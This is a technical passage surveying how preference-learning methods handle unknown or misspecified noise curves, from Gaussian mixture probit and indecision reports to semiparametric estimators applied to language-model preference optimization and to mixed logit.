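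One of Geweke and Keane's conditions excludes this case by requiring the utilities in the data to cover a continuous range. In a survey of comparisons, much of that range comes from questions that trade one feature against another. If respondents split evenly on such a question, any symmetric link implies that the two options have equal utility, which gives the ratio of the features' weights. A mixture with free means could instead explain the split by a preference for one position that offsets a difference in utility. Showing the pair in both orders distinguishes the two explanations.

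Geweke and Keane also warn that a model can't relax both linearity and normality without limit. In their setting, each case has a single yes-or-no outcome, so if utility can be any function of the features, some utility function fits the data under any link. Comparisons between options are a little more informative, because the utility gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

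### Estimating utilities and noise together

Geweke and Keane estimate everything jointly with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that explores a posterior by redrawing one group of unknowns at a time while it holds the others fixed. They extend an earlier sampler by Albert and Chib for the ordinary probit model. Applied to comparisons, each round has four steps:

1. For each answer, draw a noisy utility gap from a normal distribution, restricted to positive values if the respondent picked the first option and to negative values otherwise.
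2. For each answer, draw the component that its shock came from. Components that make the noisy gap likely have a higher chance.
3. Draw new feature weights by regressing the noisy gaps on the feature differences. Answers assigned to a wide component count for less.
4. Draw new means, spreads and shares from the answers assigned to each component.

After enough rounds, the draws represent the joint posterior, so the uncertainty about the feature weights includes the uncertainty about the curve. In the third step, the mixture also limits the damage from careless answers, because an answer that contradicts a large gap usually ends up in the widest component, where it has little influence.

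However, successive draws resemble each other, and more so as components are added. Geweke and Keane found that, for most quantities, each draw was equivalent to 0.1 to 0.2 independent draws in the ordinary probit model, 0.01 to 0.06 with two components, and 0.005 to 0.05 with three, so the 8,000 draws they kept were equivalent to only 40 to 400 independent draws in the three-component model. They also found that the sampler could take many thousands of rounds to settle if it started from random values, so they ran the ordinary probit model for a few hundred rounds first.

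### Choosing the number of components

More components always allow a closer fit, so the likelihood of the best-fitting curve is a poor guide to how many to use. Geweke and Keane use the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed answers averaged over the prior. A model with more components spreads its prior over more curves, which lowers the average unless the extra curves fit the data much better. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, gives the odds between them if they were equally probable beforehand.

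They tried this on five artificial datasets, each with 2,000 choices, one feature and different noise. The table gives approximate Bayes factors calculated from their marginal likelihoods.

| True noise | Two components against probit | Three components against probit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 to 1 against | 2,440 to 1 against |
| Two normals, spreads 1 and 5 | 1.4 trillion to 1 for | 390 billion to 1 for |
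| Two normals, different means and spreads | 440 million to 1 for | 130 million to 1 for |
| Cauchy (very heavy tails) | 7 × 10³³ to 1 for | 7 × 10³³ to 1 for |
| Logistic | 5.5 to 1 against | 6.7 to 1 against |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as 16, but the marginal likelihoods imply 6.) The method easily detected heavy tails. When the noise was logistic, it slightly favored the ordinary probit model, even though that model was false. None of the models matched the logistic tails, but the discrepancy was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. A learner that chose its link this way would use a simple curve when the logistic link or something close to it was correct.

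The third dataset shows that the prior can limit a mixture. Its noise had two separate peaks, with means 4.5 apart, and neither mixture reproduced both peaks. Under the prior, the means were probably close together, because their difference had a standard deviation of only 0.63. The mixtures still predicted choices much better than the probit model did.

Two papers offer alternatives to comparing a few fixed numbers of components. *A Fully Nonparametric Modeling Approach to Binary Regression* (2014) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that sets no upper limit on the number of components and lets the data determine how many matter. It models the features and the unobserved continuous responses jointly, and its components are identifiable only if those responses are restricted. *Testing hypotheses via a mixture estimation model* (2014) instead mixes a whole logistic model with a whole probit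 model and estimates the share of each. In its simulations, the estimate converged on the correct model once the sample was large enough. The two curves can therefore be distinguished in principle, but probably not from a survey with thirty answers per person.

### Women's decisions to work

Geweke and Keane then applied the model to data on 1,555 women from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. The outcome was whether a woman did any paid work in 1988, and 80% did. The 17 features included age, children, the spouse's income, work experience and the welfare benefits she would receive if she did not work.

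Every mixture fit the data decisively better than the ordinary probit model. The Bayes factor over probit was 200,000 for the least successful mixture and about 90 million for the best, which had four components with mean zero. The marginal likelihood rose as the number of components increased from two to four, then fell slightly with five. A four-component mixture with free means was less than half as probable as the best model, which is only weak evidence that the noise was symmetric. Geweke and Keane were surprised that they could learn so much about the shape of the noise from some 1,500 observations.

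The feature weights changed much less than one might expect from the Bayes factors. In the probit model, having one more child reduced the inclination to work by the same amount as having 1,280 fewer hours of past work experience. In the best mixture, the figure was 1,040 hours. This difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, because the posterior standard deviation of the weight on the number of children was about a third of the weight's size in one model and over 40% in the other.

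The probit and mixture models differed more in their predicted probabilities. For a single 30-year-old mother of two, raising welfare benefits from zero to the highest level in the sample reduced the probability of working by 13 percentage points in the probit model and by 8 in the mixture. For a married mother of two with ten years' experience and a husband earning $25,000, the probability of not working was 0.8% in the probit model and 1.7% in the mixture. The mixture had heavier tails, so it assigned a higher probability to not working among women whose circumstances strongly favoured work.

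This is good evidence that the noise in real choices can depart from a normal distribution and that a mixture can detect the departure. It is less direct evidence about preference surveys. Each woman contributed one decision, so the noise includes every lasting difference between women that the 17 features did not capture. A survey that collects many answers from one person has less of this variation, but it also yields far fewer than 1,555 answers.

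A mixture with fixed shares also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every person and every question. *Smoothly Mixing Regressions* (Geweke and Keane, 2005) lets the probability of each component depend on observed features. The noise then depends on more than the utility gap, which a link does not allow.

### A simulated survey with indecision

Flanigan and Si tested the mixture in simulations of a short preference survey, with one respondent and an active learner. As in their tests of distorted answers, they drew 40 sets of true weights over five features and gave the respondents logistic noise with β = 10. Most of the true weight usually fell on one or two features. The learner asked 100 questions, choosing each from 50 newly drawn random pairs by Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

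These simulations were mainly meant to test whether people should be allowed to say they are undecided. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each option separately. Each feature on which A leads adds its weight times the size of the lead to A's sum, and features on which B leads add to B's sum in the same way. The utility gap t is the difference between the two sums, and their total, r, measures how much is at stake.

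Two thresholds define two kinds of indecision. A respondent is indifferent if r is below the first threshold, τ_r, meaning that hardly anything favours either option. A respondent is conflicted if r is at least τ_r but the gap is less than a fraction τ_κ of r, meaning that strong considerations nearly cancel. The following pairs illustrate this for a respondent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two features and both thresholds at 0.4.

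| A's lead on the two features | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Gap t | Total r | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 and −0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.84 | Conflicted |
| +0.2 and 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Indifferent |
| +0.9 and −0.1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.58 | Prefers A |

The first two pairs have the same utility gap, so a respondent who must choose and follows the logistic link picks A 77% of the time in both. A respondent who can report indecision always reports indifference on the second pair. On the first, noise still affects the answer. The respondent picks A with probability h(β(t − τ_κ r)) and B with probability h(β(−t − τ_κ r)), where h is the logistic curve, and otherwise reports conflict. This gives 10% for A, 1% for B and 89% for conflict.

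Flanigan and Si compared these combinations of respondent and learner:

- **Correct.** The respondent has to choose and follows the logistic link on every question, and the learner assumes exactly that. This is the ideal case for ordinary comparisons.
- **Ignore.** The respondent can report indecision, but the learner discards those reports and treats the remaining answers as ordinary comparisons. Discarded questions still count towards the 100.
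- **Utilize-4.** The respondent can pick A, pick B, or report indifference or conflict, and the learner uses all four answers.
- **Utilize-3.** This is the same, except that one answer, "undecided", covers both indifference and conflict.

When both thresholds were 0.4 and the learners knew the logistic link and its β, the l1 error after 100 questions was 0.014 for Utilize-4, 0.16 for Correct and 0.34 for Ignore. Utilize-4's error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. At that point, its average regret was 0.03% of the utility at stake, compared with 1.2% for Correct and 1.8% for Ignore. Utilize-3 did almost as well as Utilize-4, so it hardly mattered whether respondents said which kind of indecision they felt. Correct did best only when the thresholds were so high that respondents were undecided on nearly every question.

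Ignore fails partly because it has less data, but the answers it keeps are also misleading. In the conflicted pair above, a respondent who chooses picks A ten times as often as B, whereas the logistic link with β = 10 implies a ratio of only 3.3. Dropping reports of conflict raises the log-odds of the remaining answers to between one and two times their value under the learner's model. No link or mixture can correct for this, because the factor depends on r as well as on the gap. When the thresholds were raised to 0.6, Ignore's l1 error after 100 questions was 0.62, and Utilize-4's was 0.012.

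### What the mixture cost

Flanigan and Si repeated the Correct, Ignore and Utilize-4 simulations with learners that did not know the link and instead fitted a mixture of three normal distributions. The respondents' noise was still logistic. Fitting the mixture slowed learning further for Correct and Ignore but had essentially no effect on Utilize-4. Flanigan and Si conclude that letting people report indecision may reduce the risk of misspecification, because the learner can then work with weaker assumptions about the noise. They plot the learning curves but give no numbers for the size of the slowdown.

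The experiment measures how much worse a flexible learner does when the noise really is logistic. The learner with the fixed link had the right curve and the right β, so a mixture could have beaten it only by luck. Measuring the benefit of flexibility would require respondents whose noise is not logistic, such as people who lapse, and a logistic learner that models them incorrectly. Flanigan and Si simulated respondents who departed from the logistic link when undecided, but they tested only the logistic learner on them. In Geweke and Keane's artificial data, mixtures gained nothing when the noise was logistic and a great deal when its tails were heavy. This suggests what the missing test might find, though their data had 2,000 answers instead of 100.

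The mismatch between logistic and normal tails, which Flanigan and Si describe as the point of the mixture test, is too small to matter in their simulations. The weights sum to one and each feature runs from 0 to 1, so no utility gap exceeds 1 and βt never exceeds 10. Dividing the three spreads given earlier by 10 yields a mixture that matches their logistic curve to within about 0.0001, and the resulting spreads lie within the range of 0.05 to 5 that they allow. The mixture learner therefore had a close match available, and its difficulty was finding that match among all the other possible curves.

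Besides the shape of the noise, the mixture learner had to infer how noisy the respondent was, whereas the learner with the fixed link was given β. It also had to learn that the noise was symmetric, since its three means were free. Testing a logistic learner with an unknown β and a mixture with its means fixed at zero would show how much each of these adds to the slowdown. If most of it comes from the unknown β, the flexible shape slows learning less than the curves suggest, because researchers running real surveys never know β in advance either.

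Part of the slowdown may be computational. After every answer, each learner kept 200 posterior draws. With five feature weights that sum to one, the logistic learner had four unknowns and the mixture learner had twelve. If the mixture's sampler was about as efficient as Geweke and Keane's, its 200 draws were equivalent to between one and ten independent draws, though this is only a rough estimate because the samplers differ. To save time, the mixture learners also used 30 draws to score each question, while the others used 50. Less accurate scores lead a learner to choose worse questions, even if the mixture is a good noise model. But Utilize-4 had the same disadvantage and hardly slowed down, so the type of answer must matter too.

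### Why reports of indecision depend less on the link

A forced choice shows only whether the noisy utility gap was positive or negative, so the learner needs the link to infer the size of the true gap. In Flanigan and Si's model, the learner doesn't need the link to interpret a report of indifference, because respondents report indifference exactly when the total evidence is below τ_r, which the learner knows.

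Suppose there are two features with weights a and 1 − a, and the learner assigns equal probability to a = 0.3 and a = 0.7. It queries a pair in which option A leads by 0.7 on the first feature and trails by 0.1 on the second. The total evidence is 0.7a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.6a, which is below 0.4 only if a is below 0.5. A respondent with a = 0.3 will therefore report indifference and one with a = 0.7 will not, so a single answer identifies a under any link.

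A respondent who has to choose will probably pick A whether a is 0.3 or 0.7. Under the logistic link with β = 10, the respondent picks A 80% of the time if a is 0.3 and 99% of the time if a is 0.7. The answer gives the learner 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit when the respondent can report indifference. The learner also needs the link to interpret the answer, because a choice of A is evidence for a = 0.7 only to the extent that the link makes A more likely at the larger gap.

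Every answer other than indifference also gives noise-free information, because it implies that the total evidence is at least τ_r. By picking questions near the threshold, an active learner can repeatedly narrow the range of possible weights, as in a binary search. This probably explains much of Utilize-4's accuracy and insensitivity to the noise model.

Reports of conflict do depend on the link, but they provide more information than forced choices. With τ_κ at 0.4 and no noise, a respondent reports conflict when the evidence for one option is between 3/7 and 7/3 of the evidence for the other. This bounds the ratio from both sides, whereas a choice bounds it from only one. Forced choices also give the learner only one reference point, a utility gap of zero, while the conflict band has a known width in units of utility. The learner can therefore gauge the noise by how often answers land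 outside the band when they should be inside, since larger noise makes this more frequent.

Both advantages rely on known thresholds. Flanigan and Si also tested a learner that estimated the thresholds, and it was almost as fast as the one given them, but it was also given the logistic link. None of their learners had to estimate the thresholds and the noise together, as a learner with real respondents would. The two could be hard to separate, since a respondent who often reports conflict might have a wide band or a narrower one with little noise.

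Real respondents would also report indecision less accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse the "indifferent" option to avoid the effort of deciding. In their model, if the respondent with a = 0.7 in the example above carelessly clicks "indifferent", the learner assigns zero probability to the true weight, and no later answer can restore it. Replacing the logistic link with a mixture would not help, because the link doesn't affect how the learner interprets that report. The learner would need a lapse rate for reports of indifference, as it does for choices, so these reports would also require an assumption about noise.

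## Learning the curve without assuming its shape

A mixture of normal distributions can take many shapes, but a researcher still has to choose the number of components and a prior for them. Semiparametric methods avoid these choices. They model utility in a chosen form, such as a weighted sum of features, and assume only that the probability of picking the first option is some function of the utility gap. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the two options affect the answer only through one number, the index. Most versions also require the function to rise with the gap. Whatever the function's shape, two questions with the same gap get the same choice probability, so the model can't represent noise that depends on more than the gap.

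### What choice rates reveal without a curve

If the curve is increasing, respondents choose the better option more often when the utility gap is larger. This ordering alone can reveal a lot about the utilities. The respondent with normal noise in the earlier examples had weights of 1 and 3 on two features. Let a and b stand for those weights, and suppose a learner doesn't know them but has enough answers to know the following choice rates exactly.

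| Question | Gap | Share picking the better option |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of the first feature | a | 84.1% |
| One unit of the second feature | b | 99.87% |
| 3.5 units of the first against one of the second | 3.5a − b | 69.1% |
| One unit of the second against two of the first | b − 2a | 84.1% |

The top two rows show only that b is larger than a. In the third row, the share is above one half, so 3.5a exceeds b, and it is below 84.1%, so 3.5a − b is smaller than a. The ratio of the weights, b/a, therefore lies between 2.5 and 3.5 under any increasing, symmetric curve. The last row has the same share as the top row, and equal shares mean equal gaps, so b − 2a = a and the ratio is exactly 3.

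Kallus gives a general condition for such reasoning to determine the utilities. Suppose the learner could replace every gap t with a distorted gap m(t) and fit the data equally well with a different curve. For any three options, the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the data contain enough triples with different gaps, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of t. A few options are not enough. For example, items with utilities 0, 1 and 4 have gaps of 1, 3 and 4, and a free curve can fit their choice rates with any two gaps between neighboring items, as long as the second is larger.

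The overall scale stays unknown, as it does under a fixed link with an unknown β.

### From choice rates to estimators

Real data contain single answers instead of exact rates. To handle this, Kallus draws on four econometric methods that differ in how much of the curve they try to recover.

Cosslett (1983) fits the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate set of weights. The method sorts the questions by the gap these weights imply, then groups neighbouring questions until the share of "first option" answers never falls from one group to the next. Suppose five questions in order of gap have the answers 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the respondent picked the first option. The third answer breaks the order, so the method averages it with the second, and the fitted probabilities are 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. The weights are scored by the probability of all five answers together, which is ¼. Different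 weights that swap the second and third questions would give 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a probability of 1, so they score higher. The score is hard to maximize because it depends only on the order of the gaps, so it stays constant as the weights change slightly and jumps when two questions trade places.

Klein and Spady (1993) use a smooth curve instead. For each question i, the learner averages the answers to the other questions, giving more weight to those with a similar gap:

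g(t(i)) = Σ K((t(i) − t(j))/d) z(j) / Σ K((t(i) − t(j))/d),

where both sums leave out question i, z(j) is the answer to question j, and K is a bell-shaped weighting function. The bandwidth d determines what counts as similar. A wide bandwidth blurs the steep part of the curve, and a narrow one leaves few answers to average. The learner plugs the estimated curve into the likelihood and looks for the weights that maximize it. Small errors in the curve hardly affect the weights, because near the true weights their effect is roughly proportional to their square. The curve does not have to rise, however, so reversing the sign of every weight fits equally well, and the learner has to check the sign afterwards.

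Manski's maximum score method (1975) needs no curve. It picks the weights that make the sign of the gap match as many answers as possible. For the table above, it can only place the ratio between 2 and 3.5, because it ignores the size of each majority. But it allows the noise to vary in any way from question to question, as long as the respondent picks the better option more than half the time. A single-index model does not allow this much variation. Kallus warns that signs alone can rarely identify a utility function much more complex than a weighted sum.

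Han (1987) takes every pair of questions in which the respondent picked the first option in one and the second option in the other, and counts how often the question where they picked the first option has the larger fitted gap. It chooses the weights whose ordering of the questions maximizes this count. Han's method uses the whole curve because it compares each gap with all the others, whereas Manski's compares each gap only with zero.

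This difference affects how fast the error shrinks as answers accumulate. With linear utility, the error of Manski's method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many answers. The error of Han's method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), as with a known link, so halving it takes four times as many. Han's estimates are still generally less precise than Klein and Spady's for the same number of answers.

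### A language model as the index

Kallus applies these ideas to language models. The developer wants the model that earns the highest average reward while its average divergence from a reference model stays within a budget. If the divergence is of the Kullback-Leibler kind, the best model π satisfies

r(x, y) = c · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + A(x),

where r is the reward of response y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, c is a positive number that depends on the budget, and A(x) depends only on the prompt. For two responses to the same prompt, A(x) cancels. The reward gap is therefore c times the difference between the two log ratios, which anyone can compute from the models.

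If people's choices depend on the reward gap through an unknown curve, they also depend on the difference in log ratios through an unknown curve that includes c. The choices then follow a single-index model whose index is this difference, computed from the language model. Direct preference optimization uses the same index but assumes the curve is logistic.

The unknown scale doesn't matter here, because the developer can adjust c to meet the budget. Kallus proposes making this adjustment after training, using a separate set of prompts, and proves that the resulting error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of prompts.

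He develops three learners:

- The profiled learner follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting a non-decreasing curve and improving the language model with that curve held fixed. Kallus proves that the ideal version converges to the best model, but not how fast.
- The plug-in learner follows Klein and Spady. Its guaranteed rate depends on how complex the class of models is. If the true curve is smooth enough, having to estimate it does not slow that rate.
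- The ranking learner follows Han and estimates no curve. Its guarantee can be much weaker for complex classes. In one case, the plug-in learner's error falls at about n^(−1/4) and the ranking learner's at about n^(−1/12), so halving the error would take 16 times as much data for one and 4,096 times for the other. These are upper bounds, and the difference in practice may be smaller.

The ranking learner's count changes in jumps, so gradient training can't maximize it. Kallus replaces it with log(1 + exp(−(s(i) + s(j)))), where s(i) is the amount by which the chosen response leads the rejected one in comparison i. This is the direct preference optimization loss applied to two comparisons at once. The replacement has a logistic shape again, and the guarantee for the exact count doesn't cover it.

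The guarantees also require that the network can represent the best model. Otherwise, each learner approaches its own best approximation, which may fit people's choices well but still produce a model with lower reward.

### Two tests with a known reward

To test the learners, Kallus simulated answers from an equal mixture of two logistic curves,

½σ(4(t − s)) + ½σ(4(t + s)),

where σ is the logistic curve with β = 1 and the shift s controls the departure from it. At s = 0, the respondent picks the better option 98% of the time when the gap is 1. At s = 1.5, that falls to 56%, and the share then climbs to 75% at a gap of 1.5 and 94% at a gap of 2. The curve has a plateau around zero, like that of a mixture of normals with widely separated means.

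Each simulation used 1,000 comparisons, prompts described by 20 normally distributed numbers, ten possible responses and a small neural network. Kallus repeated each one 1,000 times and compared the methods' rewards at the same divergence budget. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, direct preference optimization got worse. The ranking learner did too, though it still did well under small shifts. The profiled learner got lower rewards than the plug-in learner, but its rewards fell little as the curve changed.

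The plug-in learner performed best throughout, even at s = 0, where direct preference optimization assumes the correct shape. Leaving the curve free therefore didn't visibly hurt its performance with 1,000 comparisons, possibly because averaging over neighbouring answers also limits overfitting.

The second test involved training Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Kallus took 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, generated two responses to each, and scored them with an existing reward model that served as the true reward. The simulated choices followed the same family of curves. Again the methods performed similarly when the curve was logistic, and direct preference optimization deteriorated as the shift increased. This time the ranking learner was the most stable of the three, while the two that estimate a curve were noisy. Both needed a 5% share of a logistic curve mixed into their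 estimates to keep the training signal from vanishing.

Kallus advises reading the second test qualitatively because it was repeated only four times. Neither test used human answers, and a shift of 1.5 is far larger than the difference between the logistic and probit links. The tests show that a badly wrong curve can lower the reward of a trained model and that a flexible learner can avoid much of that loss, but not how often real annotators answer as the tests assumed.

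### Alternating between ratings and curve

The isotonic Bradley-Terry model of Yamasaki gives each player or item a rating of its own, without features, and assumes only that the win probability is a symmetric, non-decreasing function of the difference in ratings. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It fits the ratings with the logistic link.
2. With the ratings fixed, it groups neighbouring differences as in Cosslett's method and joins the fitted probabilities with straight lines.
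3. With the curve fixed, it adjusts the ratings by gradient steps that never raise the training error.
4. It repeats the last two steps a number of times chosen by cross-validation, which tests each number on data held back from the fit.

The training error can't rise, but the problem is no longer convex, so the procedure may not find the best fit. Too many rounds also lead to overfitting. The fitted curve can reach 0 or 1, and a single comparison that goes the other way would then make the log-loss infinite, so the main experiments use squared error.

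In those experiments, 25 to 400 simulated players met 1, 5 or 25 times per pair, and the true link was the very heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. Across 1,000 trials per setting, the isotonic model often predicted unseen pairings better than the logistic one. Updating the curve once, using the original ratings, was usually enough.

Yamasaki attributes the gains with plentiful data to the logistic model's wrong link, and the gains with very little data to overfitting, because the logistic model assigns extreme ratings to players with few matches. A prior that keeps ratings moderate might have achieved much of the same small-sample improvement with a logistic curve, so those gains are weak evidence for learning the curve's shape from data.

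The isotonic model also ranked players better in most cases, as measured by Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Part of this improvement may come from ties, since the fitted curve can be flat at one half. A model that orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly and 20 wrongly has a tau of 0.60. If 20 of those pairs, half of them correct and half wrong, become ties, the usual formula with a correction for ties gives 0.67 without any new information about the players.

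The isotonic model predicted results in the Premier League (20 teams) and Major League Baseball (30 teams) better mainly when it had little training data. For 457 tennis players on the ATP tour, it predicted better over a wider range of training data sizes. Yamasaki suggests that the logistic curve may be wrong for tennis, but the true curve is unknown, so this can't be checked directly.

### Using only the direction of a preference

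Another way to avoid the link is to ask only which of two policies is better, not by how much. Zhang and Ying (2025) train simulated robots this way in *Sign-SZPO*. At each step, the algorithm changes all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, runs both the old and the new policy, and asks a judge to compare the results. If most judgments favour the new policy, the parameters move in that direction. Otherwise, they move the opposite way.

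The method assumes that the judge's link is smooth, symmetric and increasing, with a positive slope at zero. These assumptions don't ensure that most votes go to the policy with the higher average score. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one in 90% of runs and 20 points less in the rest, which makes it 1.1 points worse on average. A judge with a logistic link and β = 1 who compares single runs will prefer the new policy 66% of the time, but one who compares the average scores of large batches will usually prefer the old policy. The method's guarantee therefore depends on the batch size, and it is only a guarantee that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes no longer help. Halving the part of the error due to having few votes takes 16 times as many comparisons per step.

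Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a judge whose link was either logistic or linear. The closest competitor, ZPG, searches the same way but assumes a logistic link to calculate the size of each difference. The table gives the average final score over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
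|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online direct preference optimization | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the judge's link changed from logistic to linear, ZPG lost 22% of its score on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. With the logistic judge, ZPG scored slightly higher than Sign-SZPO because it assumes the correct link, while Sign-SZPO ignores the link. The bottom two methods did badly even when they assumed the correct link, so most of their disadvantage has another cause.

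These experiments compared only one pair of runs per step, although the theory calls for large batches. Zhang and Ying explain that the simulated environments are mostly deterministic, so one run represents a policy well. A single answer would not represent a language model well if its answers vary widely.

### What the freedom costs

For linear utility, statistical theory gives an exact account of what a learner loses by not knowing the curve. If the learner changes its weights slightly, the predicted gap of each question shifts by an amount that depends on the feature differences x. A change in the curve can imitate any shift that is the same for all questions with equal gaps. An answer therefore gives information about the weights only through the part of x that differs from the average among such questions. Writing x̄(t) for that average and h for the true link, the information per answer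 is the mean of

h′(t)²/[h(t)(1 − h(t))] · (x − x̄(t))(x − x̄(t))ᵀ.

When the link is known, x replaces x − x̄(t) in the formula. The version with x − x̄(t) gives the highest precision any method can achieve in large samples without knowing the curve, and Kallus reports that Klein and Spady's estimator reaches it.

The information is zero if a survey varies one feature at a time by one unit, because all questions with the same gap then have the same x. If the feature differences are normally distributed, x̄(t) is proportional to t, and the learner loses only information about the scale, which a logistic learner with an unknown β also lacks. But a free curve is least needed in this design, because Li and Duan proved that a logistic fit then finds the right proportions even when its curve is wrong.

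The disadvantage of not assuming a shape looks smaller when the goal is just to rank a list of items. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) scores each item by its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, the algorithm compares each unplaced item with a random opponent, and places an item once its win share is clearly above or below the relevant boundary. The number of comparisons needed is roughly the sum over items of 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between an item's score and the boundary.

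They prove that an algorithm that knows the exact link can improve on this by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as all choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Knowing the link helps so little because the hard part of ranking is separating items with nearly equal scores, which takes many answers under any curve. The limit no longer applies when answers are almost free of error. A sorting algorithm can then find the best of n items with about n log n comparisons, while their algorithm needs about n² log n.

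Simulations by Heckel and colleagues with ten items are consistent with this. The algorithm that assumes no link matched or beat two specialized competitors unless some probabilities were close to 1. When they replaced a small share of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers, the competitors failed much more often. But this is a harsher test than a wrong link, because random replacements destroy the consistent order of the items as well as the curve.

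For some purposes, the win probabilities are enough. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define scores for language-model leaderboards directly from choice probabilities, for instance as a model's average win rate. They provide confidence intervals that remain valid when a machine-learning model estimates those probabilities. But an average win rate changes when weak competitors join the list, and it does not measure how much better one model is than another.

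### Doing without utilities

Strong stochastic transitivity is an even weaker assumption than a single index. It requires only that the items have an order and that a better item beats every opponent at least as often as a worse item does. Every model with an increasing link satisfies this condition, but so do many patterns of win probabilities that no link can produce.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with four cars. A buyer prefers car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 to car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 to car 4 with certainty. Under any link, the first two probabilities imply that the gap between cars 1 and 2 exceeds the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must exceed the gap between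 cars 2 and 4, but the last two probabilities imply the opposite. These preferences could arise if the buyer always picks the car with much better fuel economy and otherwise decides by comfort.

For n items with one comparison per pair, Shah and colleagues study the average squared error of the estimated choice probabilities. If the link is known and meets mild conditions, maximum likelihood achieves an error proportional to 1/n. With only strong stochastic transitivity, the best possible method has an error of at most about (log n)²/n, which is nearly as good. The main difficulty is computation, because that method has to search through all possible orders of the items, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can carry it out. The fast method they analyse, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of answers, has a larger error, proportional to 1/√n.

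In their simulations, a probit fit worked well on answers from a logistic link. It failed when the better item won 90% of the time no matter how much better it was, and its error stayed constant as the number of items grew. An increasing curve with a sudden jump at zero would have fitted those answers perfectly, so the error came entirely from the assumed shape of the link.

Shah and colleagues show that two weaker conditions, moderate and weak stochastic transitivity, leave the worst-case error almost as large as it is with no assumption. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) drops transitivity altogether and instead assumes that a few underlying factors approximately determine the whole table of probabilities.

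### Why small samples can favour the logistic curve

Assuming the wrong curve causes an error that more answers don't reduce. Leaving the curve free adds random error, which shrinks as answers accumulate but can be the larger of the two when answers are few. Ten answers to questions near even odds determine the local choice probability with a standard error of 0.16. Suitably scaled logistic and probit links differ by at most 0.01, and detecting a difference of that size with a standard error half as large would take about 10,000 answers near the same gap. In a survey with thirty answers per person, a free curve would mostly reflect random variation.

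Larger departures are easier to detect. Kallus's respondent with a shift of 1.5 picks the better option 56% of the time at a gap where the unshifted curve predicts 98%, so ten answers near that gap would usually reveal the difference. Careless answering is harder to detect than this shift but easier than the smaller departures. Distinguishing a respondent who flips a coin on 10% of questions from one with a lower β took about 160 answers at a gap of 4. A logistic curve with a lapse rate models careless answering with one extra parameter, so it needs less data than a curve that could take any shape.

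Researchers can also pool answers across people. A thousand respondents with thirty answers each provide 30,000 answers for estimating one common curve, which the learner can then hold fixed while it infers each person's weights. This works only if people share the same curve, up to a personal β. If they don't, the pooled curve is an average that may describe none of them.

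## When noise depends on more than the utility gap

A curve fitted to pooled answers can take any shape, but it still gives two questions with the same utility gap the same choice probability. Pooling itself can break this rule, because people who want different things can produce choice rates that no link allows for. Suppose half of a population cares only about the first of two features and the other half only about the second, each with a weight of 2. Everyone follows the logistic link with β = 1. The average weights are 1 and 1, and under them the utility gap is 2 in each of these questions:

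| A's lead on the two features | Gap for the first group | Gap for the second group | Share picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| +2 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 74% |
| +3 and −1 | 6 | −2 | 56% |

Swapping the two features in each question doesn't change the shares, so if the survey asks both versions, a single set of weights has to weight the features equally. Every link then predicts the same share for all three rows.

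### A mixture over noise and a mixture over people

In a Gaussian mixture there is one set of utilities, and chance picks a noise component afresh for every answer. With features x and weights w, the choice probability is F(w·x), where F may have an irregular shape. In the population above, each person instead has lasting weights of their own. If group g has weights w_g and makes up a share π_g of the population, the probability of choosing the first option is

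Σ π_g σ(w_g·x),

where σ is the logistic curve. This depends on several utility gaps at once.

The two kinds of mixture also predict different rates at which people repeat their answer when asked the same question again. If everyone in the example answered the last question twice, 89% would give the same answer both times. If the 56% share came from irregular noise instead, only 51% would give the same answer both times.

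Econometricians call the second kind of model mixed logit, and they usually use a continuous distribution of weights instead of a few groups. When one person answers several questions, a learner multiplies the probabilities of their answers under each possible set of weights, then averages the products over the population. If the answers are anonymous, the learner can only average each answer's probability separately, which discards the evidence that people who give one answer tend to give certain others.

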